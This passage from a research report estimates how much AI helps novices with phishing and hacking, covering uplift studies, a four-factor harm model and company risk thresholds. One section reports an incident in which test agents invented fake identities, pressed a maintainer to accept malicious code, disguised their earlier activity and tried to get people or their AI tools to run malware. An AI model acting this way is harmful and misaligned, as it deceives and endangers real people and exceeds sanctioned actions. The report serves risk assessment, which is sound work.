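| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 test | Automated tool | Researchers' own email; adapted spam | No | Click | 101 recipients | 54%, against 54% and 12% |
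| Czybik and colleagues | Automated tool | One expert; generic emails to similar staff | No | Click | About 3,900 staff | 10.4%, against 24.2% and 5.9% |
| IBM | Professionals using ChatGPT | The same team's own email | No | Click | 1,600 employees | 11%, against 14% |
| Bethany and colleagues | Language model | Communications professionals | No | Click and login details | About 9,000 employees | About equal overall |
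| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | AI agent | Recruits with six hours of training | No | Installing an app | 22 participants | 46%, against 18% |
| Brigham Young pilot | GPT-4 | Students with some training | No | Saying they would click | 25 targets | 28%, against 21% |
| Rajivan and Gonzalez | Amateurs without a model | Each other | No | Reactions in a fictional inbox | 105 writers, 340 recipients | Starting example explained about 15% of the variation |
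| Mai and colleagues | Models answering fixed prompts | Experts' idea of a web search | No | Rated usefulness | 20,088 answers | 5.6% scored high for actionability |
| Heiding and Lermen | Reporters using chatbots | None | Arguably | Click | 108 volunteers | 11% |
| *Jailbreaking Generative AI* | Students with chatbots | Students with the internet | Yes | Finishing a mock attack | 30 students | 15 of 15, against 3 of 15 |
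| Aguirre and colleagues (hacking) | Novices with chatbots | Novices without | Yes | Finishing the easiest attack chain | 157, including technical participants | 18 points higher |
| Wan and colleagues (hacking) | Novices with Llama 3 | The same people without | Yes | Phases completed | 31 novices | 22% more, not significant |
| Hong and colleagues (biology) | Novices with models | Novices with the internet | Yes | Three central laboratory tasks | 153 novices | 5.2%, against 6.6% |

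Only one of the four studies in which novices clearly used a model was about deception, and its messages had no recipients.

### The four factors of harm

To estimate the yearly harm from a type of attack, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply four factors:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × loss per success

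One of their examples is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They assume that without AI, 10 criminal groups each attack 200 small or medium-sized firms a year. If 6.4% of the attacks succeed and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, victims lose about $102 million a year.

A novice trial mainly measures a change in the success rate. If the other factors stay the same, the extra harm is:

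extra harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × uplift × loss per success

Other kinds of study inform the other factors:

| Factor | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Forum posts, company reports, and the help AI gave novices with starting hacking challenges | A count of people who took up scamming because of AI |
| Attempts per attacker | Times and costs from IBM, Harvard and Braunschweig | Times for novices, and what they do with the hours saved |
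| Success rate | Click rates for AI alone and for experts | Rates for novices with and without a model |
| Loss per success | Complaints to the FBI about AI-enabled fraud | What the same offenders would have stolen without AI |

Because the factors multiply, a study of one factor can miss most of the change in harm. Suppose AI leads to 1.5 times as many attackers, four times as many attempts per attacker and a success rate 1.5 times as high, while the loss per success stays the same. Harm rises ninefold. Murray and colleagues divide such increases among the factors by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Here, attempts account for 63% of the increase, and attackers and the success rate for about 18% each. A phishing experiment that measured only the success rate would find a 1.5-fold increase.

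The factors also affect each other. Suppose 1,000 scammers succeed in 10% of their attempts, and AI brings in another 1,000 who make as many attempts but succeed in only 4%. The average success rate falls to 7%, which looks as if scammers are becoming less skilled, but the number of victims rises by 40%.

### What a 54% click rate implies

The automated emails in the Harvard experiment got clicks from 54% of recipients, about the same as the expert email. Suppose a novice using the tool matched that rate. If unaided novices got clicks from 12% of recipients, as the adapted spam did, the uplift would be 42 percentage points, or 4.5 times as many clicks. If they got clicks from 40%, it would be 14 points, or 1.35 times as many.

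The unaided rate could plausibly be that high, since a beginner might also have thought of offering students a job.

The novice might also use the tool badly, for example by not adapting its instructions to new targets. If this cut the click rate to 30%, the uplift would be 18 points in the first case, and in the second the novice would do 10 points worse than without the tool.

Parity with experts therefore puts only loose limits on the uplift. If unaided novices do no better than experts, a novice who matches the experts with the model's help can't be worse off for using it, so the uplift could be anything from zero to 54 percentage points. A larger experiment would measure the 54% more precisely, but it would barely narrow that range unless it also included unaided novices.

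### When an agent does the whole job

All this assumes that the novice's skill still matters. If an AI agent can carry out an attack from a one-line request, an expert and a beginner who make the same request should get about the same result. Testing the agent alone would then show what an assisted novice can do, without the expense of recruiting novices.

The best evidence comparing assisted novices with AI alone comes from hacking. In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues at RAND reported giving the challenges from RAND's novice trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the trial, almost nobody had finished the harder challenges, even with up to eight hours and, in the AI group, chatbots from 2025. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when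 a process froze.

These AI-alone results help measure uplift because RAND had already measured how people did without an agent. Those people nearly always failed the harder challenges, so almost all of the agent's success on them counts as uplift. In phishing, unaided beginners sometimes succeed, but nobody knows how often.

The comparison also shows that novice trials go out of date quickly. RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026, and four weeks later its follow-up showed that newer systems had overtaken the results. A test of AI alone takes much less time to repeat for each new model.

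However, no novices ran the agent. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same, though they acknowledge that some non-technical users may find installing and running it daunting. They also saw one model build on progress that another had made against the same target, so some solutions may not have been independent. The biggest difference from social engineering is that the targets had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond.

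An agent did face suspicious people in July 2026, during hacking tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

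In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

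Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to solve a difficult challenge, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed. It chose its targets, invented the identities and wrote the follow-up messages itself, so a novice running it would have needed no skill at those steps.

But the attempt failed, and we can't infer much from one failure about how often such attempts would work. An attacker who succeeds half the time also fails on half of first tries. AISI thinks the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. It also notes that the public can't get these models in the configurations it tested.

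Criminals have used agents for large parts of real attacks too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts an Anthropic investigation of a criminal with limited technical skills who extorted 17 organisations in a month. The person's coding agent broke into networks, stole data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. This is one of the clearest cases of an apparent novice with an agent, although nobody knows what the same person would have managed alone. CyberScoop covers a report on a breach in which agents did nearly all the work. The attackers took about 34 hours to obtain over 2,100 access tokens, which can open accounts without a password. That attack was linked to ShinyHunters, an established criminal group, so it is better evidence of speed than of help for beginners.

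Evidence from hacking competitions suggests that the user's skill can still matter. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analyses 2,299 messages between contestants and an AI assistant. Many teams planned to work alongside the assistant but handed it entire tasks under time pressure. Whether this helped depended strongly on expertise, because experts gave the assistant more technical detail and wrote better prompts.

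A larger competition run by the training company Hack The Box had similar results. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that didn't. Experienced teams became much more productive with agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. The competition didn't assign agents to teams at random, so the teams that used them may have differed in other ways.

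These results may be compatible with RAND's. A simple prompt may be enough when an agent can already solve the challenge, while expertise may help when the agent gets stuck. If so, the user's skill will matter less for any given task as agents improve, but it will still matter for tasks at the limit of their abilities. Persuading a wary stranger may be one of those tasks, though no published experiment has shown how much the user's skill affects the result.

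### From an agent's results to a novice's

To test whether the operator's skill matters, researchers could ask 30 novices and 30 experts to write instructions for the same phishing agent, run each set unchanged, and compare how many recipients the resulting emails deceive. If the two groups did equally well and results varied little between people, AI-alone tests would be a good substitute for tests of assisted novices. Researchers would still need a group working without AI to calculate the uplift.

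The novice also has to get hold of the agent and persuade it to help. Suppose 80% of novices can get an agent running, and it agrees to help 70% of those. Then 56% of all novices get help, and the rest write their own emails. If the help works equally well for everyone who gets it, the uplift across the whole group is:

uplift = share who get help × (agent's success rate − unaided success rate)

At the Harvard tool's 54% rate, this comes to about 24 points if the unaided rate is 12%, and about 8 points if it is 40%. Both figures are just over half what they would be if every novice got help.

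Murray and colleagues leave out this reduction. They assume that attackers can use all of a model's abilities, on the grounds that determined people can still get around most safeguards. This is reasonable for a criminal syndicate, but Hughes and colleagues thought the effort of getting around safeguards put beginners off. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that explicitly modelling access will become more important as safeguards improve.

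Other steps may also stop a novice, since writing the email is only a small part of a phishing operation. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned in January 2025 against treating a capability as a threat, citing adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. Researchers had written thousands of papers about these, but there were hardly any documented cases of criminals using them to cause harm.

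Infrastructure is less of an obstacle now that coding agents can build a fake login page. Turning stolen access into money is still difficult, but a novice may not have to do it. One attacker that Murray and colleagues model is an *initial access broker*, who steals login details and sells them to ransomware groups. A novice who could collect passwords but not launder money might do the same, if they could find a buyer who trusted them. The victim could then lose much more than the novice earned from the sale.

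### How risk models handle amateurs

Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack. In one, an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 sends phishing emails to a small firm or regional bank, gets into an inbox and changes the payment details on a genuine invoice. They estimated that the AI systems available in late 2025 increased expected harm more in this scenario than in any of the other eight.

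Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimate that AI helps novice social engineers most, so the estimate isn't direct evidence of that effect. Nine human experts assessed only one scenario, a ransomware attack. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human experts' by 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also predicted a much larger increase in total harm. The simulated experts may therefore have underestimated the increase for phishing too, though nobody has compared their phishing estimates with those of human experts.

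The models also base their estimates on AI's scores on two sets of hacking problems, because the researchers had no suitable benchmark for social engineering. The phishing result therefore combines hacking scores with a language model's estimate of how much an AI with those scores would help an amateur scammer. The simulated experts justified their answers by citing AI's ability to research targets and personalise emails, but this ability doesn't show what an amateur could do unaided.

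Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They would prefer controlled studies of attacks with and without AI, but note that these are expensive and can't measure future systems. Researchers could use their phishing model to calculate which unknown factor changes the total most. If that is the number of attackers, even a perfect trial of success rates would leave most of the uncertainty.

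### How companies set their thresholds

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of uplift. *Capability uplift* improves people's skills so that more of them can launch sophisticated attacks, and *throughput uplift* increases the scale and speed of attacks. These correspond roughly to the factors in the harm formula, since capability uplift would mostly change the number of attackers and their success rate, while throughput uplift would change the number of attempts.

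Tests of AI alone measure throughput fairly well, because researchers can time the tool and count its messages, but they measure capability uplift much less well, because that depends on what people could already do without AI. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI was giving attackers more speed and scale rather than enabling disruptive change. They based this partly on tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of 50 hacking challenges, so the conclusion is now mainly of historical interest.

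Jackson and colleagues compared the thresholds that companies had published by January 2026, several of which refer to uplift. Amazon asks whether a model would give a moderately skilled person material help beyond other publicly available research and tools, and Microsoft considers meaningful uplift to people of low to medium skill. Both thresholds concern serious hacking, not scams. Google's threshold refers to additional expected harm at severe scale, so applying it requires estimating something like the four-factor formula.

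Guru and colleagues suggest that an attacker's skill is a poor guide to the risk they pose. If so, thresholds that specify the attacker's skill could become harder to apply.

Meta's 2025 framework takes a different approach and comes closest to covering social engineering. Jackson and colleagues describe its thresholds as based on harmful outcomes, including large-scale fraud. Such a threshold depends on whether a model would make the fraud possible, whoever commits it. A model could cross it by letting a syndicate replace its workers with an AI agent, even if no novice got any uplift. Tests of AI alone could therefore be more relevant to this threshold than a novice trial, provided they covered entire scams and their costs.

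Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), the company's main framework for severe risks, tracks three areas of capability and no longer includes persuasion. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI will instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company was still using the framework for hacking in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model.

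*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that persuasion isn't even on OpenAI's list of areas for further research. The post accepts that many aspects of persuasion require a society-wide response, but argues that OpenAI should still track the risk.

The objection is stronger for scams than for political persuasion, because scams have victims and losses that researchers can count. OpenAI's investigations have uncovered several scam networks, but they find misuse only after a model is in use. The 2025 framework has no threshold for persuasion, so a new model could become much better at deceiving people without crossing one.

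Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models could provide. For social engineering, developers would currently have to rely mostly on tests of AI alone. They could make those reports more useful by stating what success rate they assume for unaided novices, how many people they expect to get past the safeguards, and which steps of the scam their tests left out.
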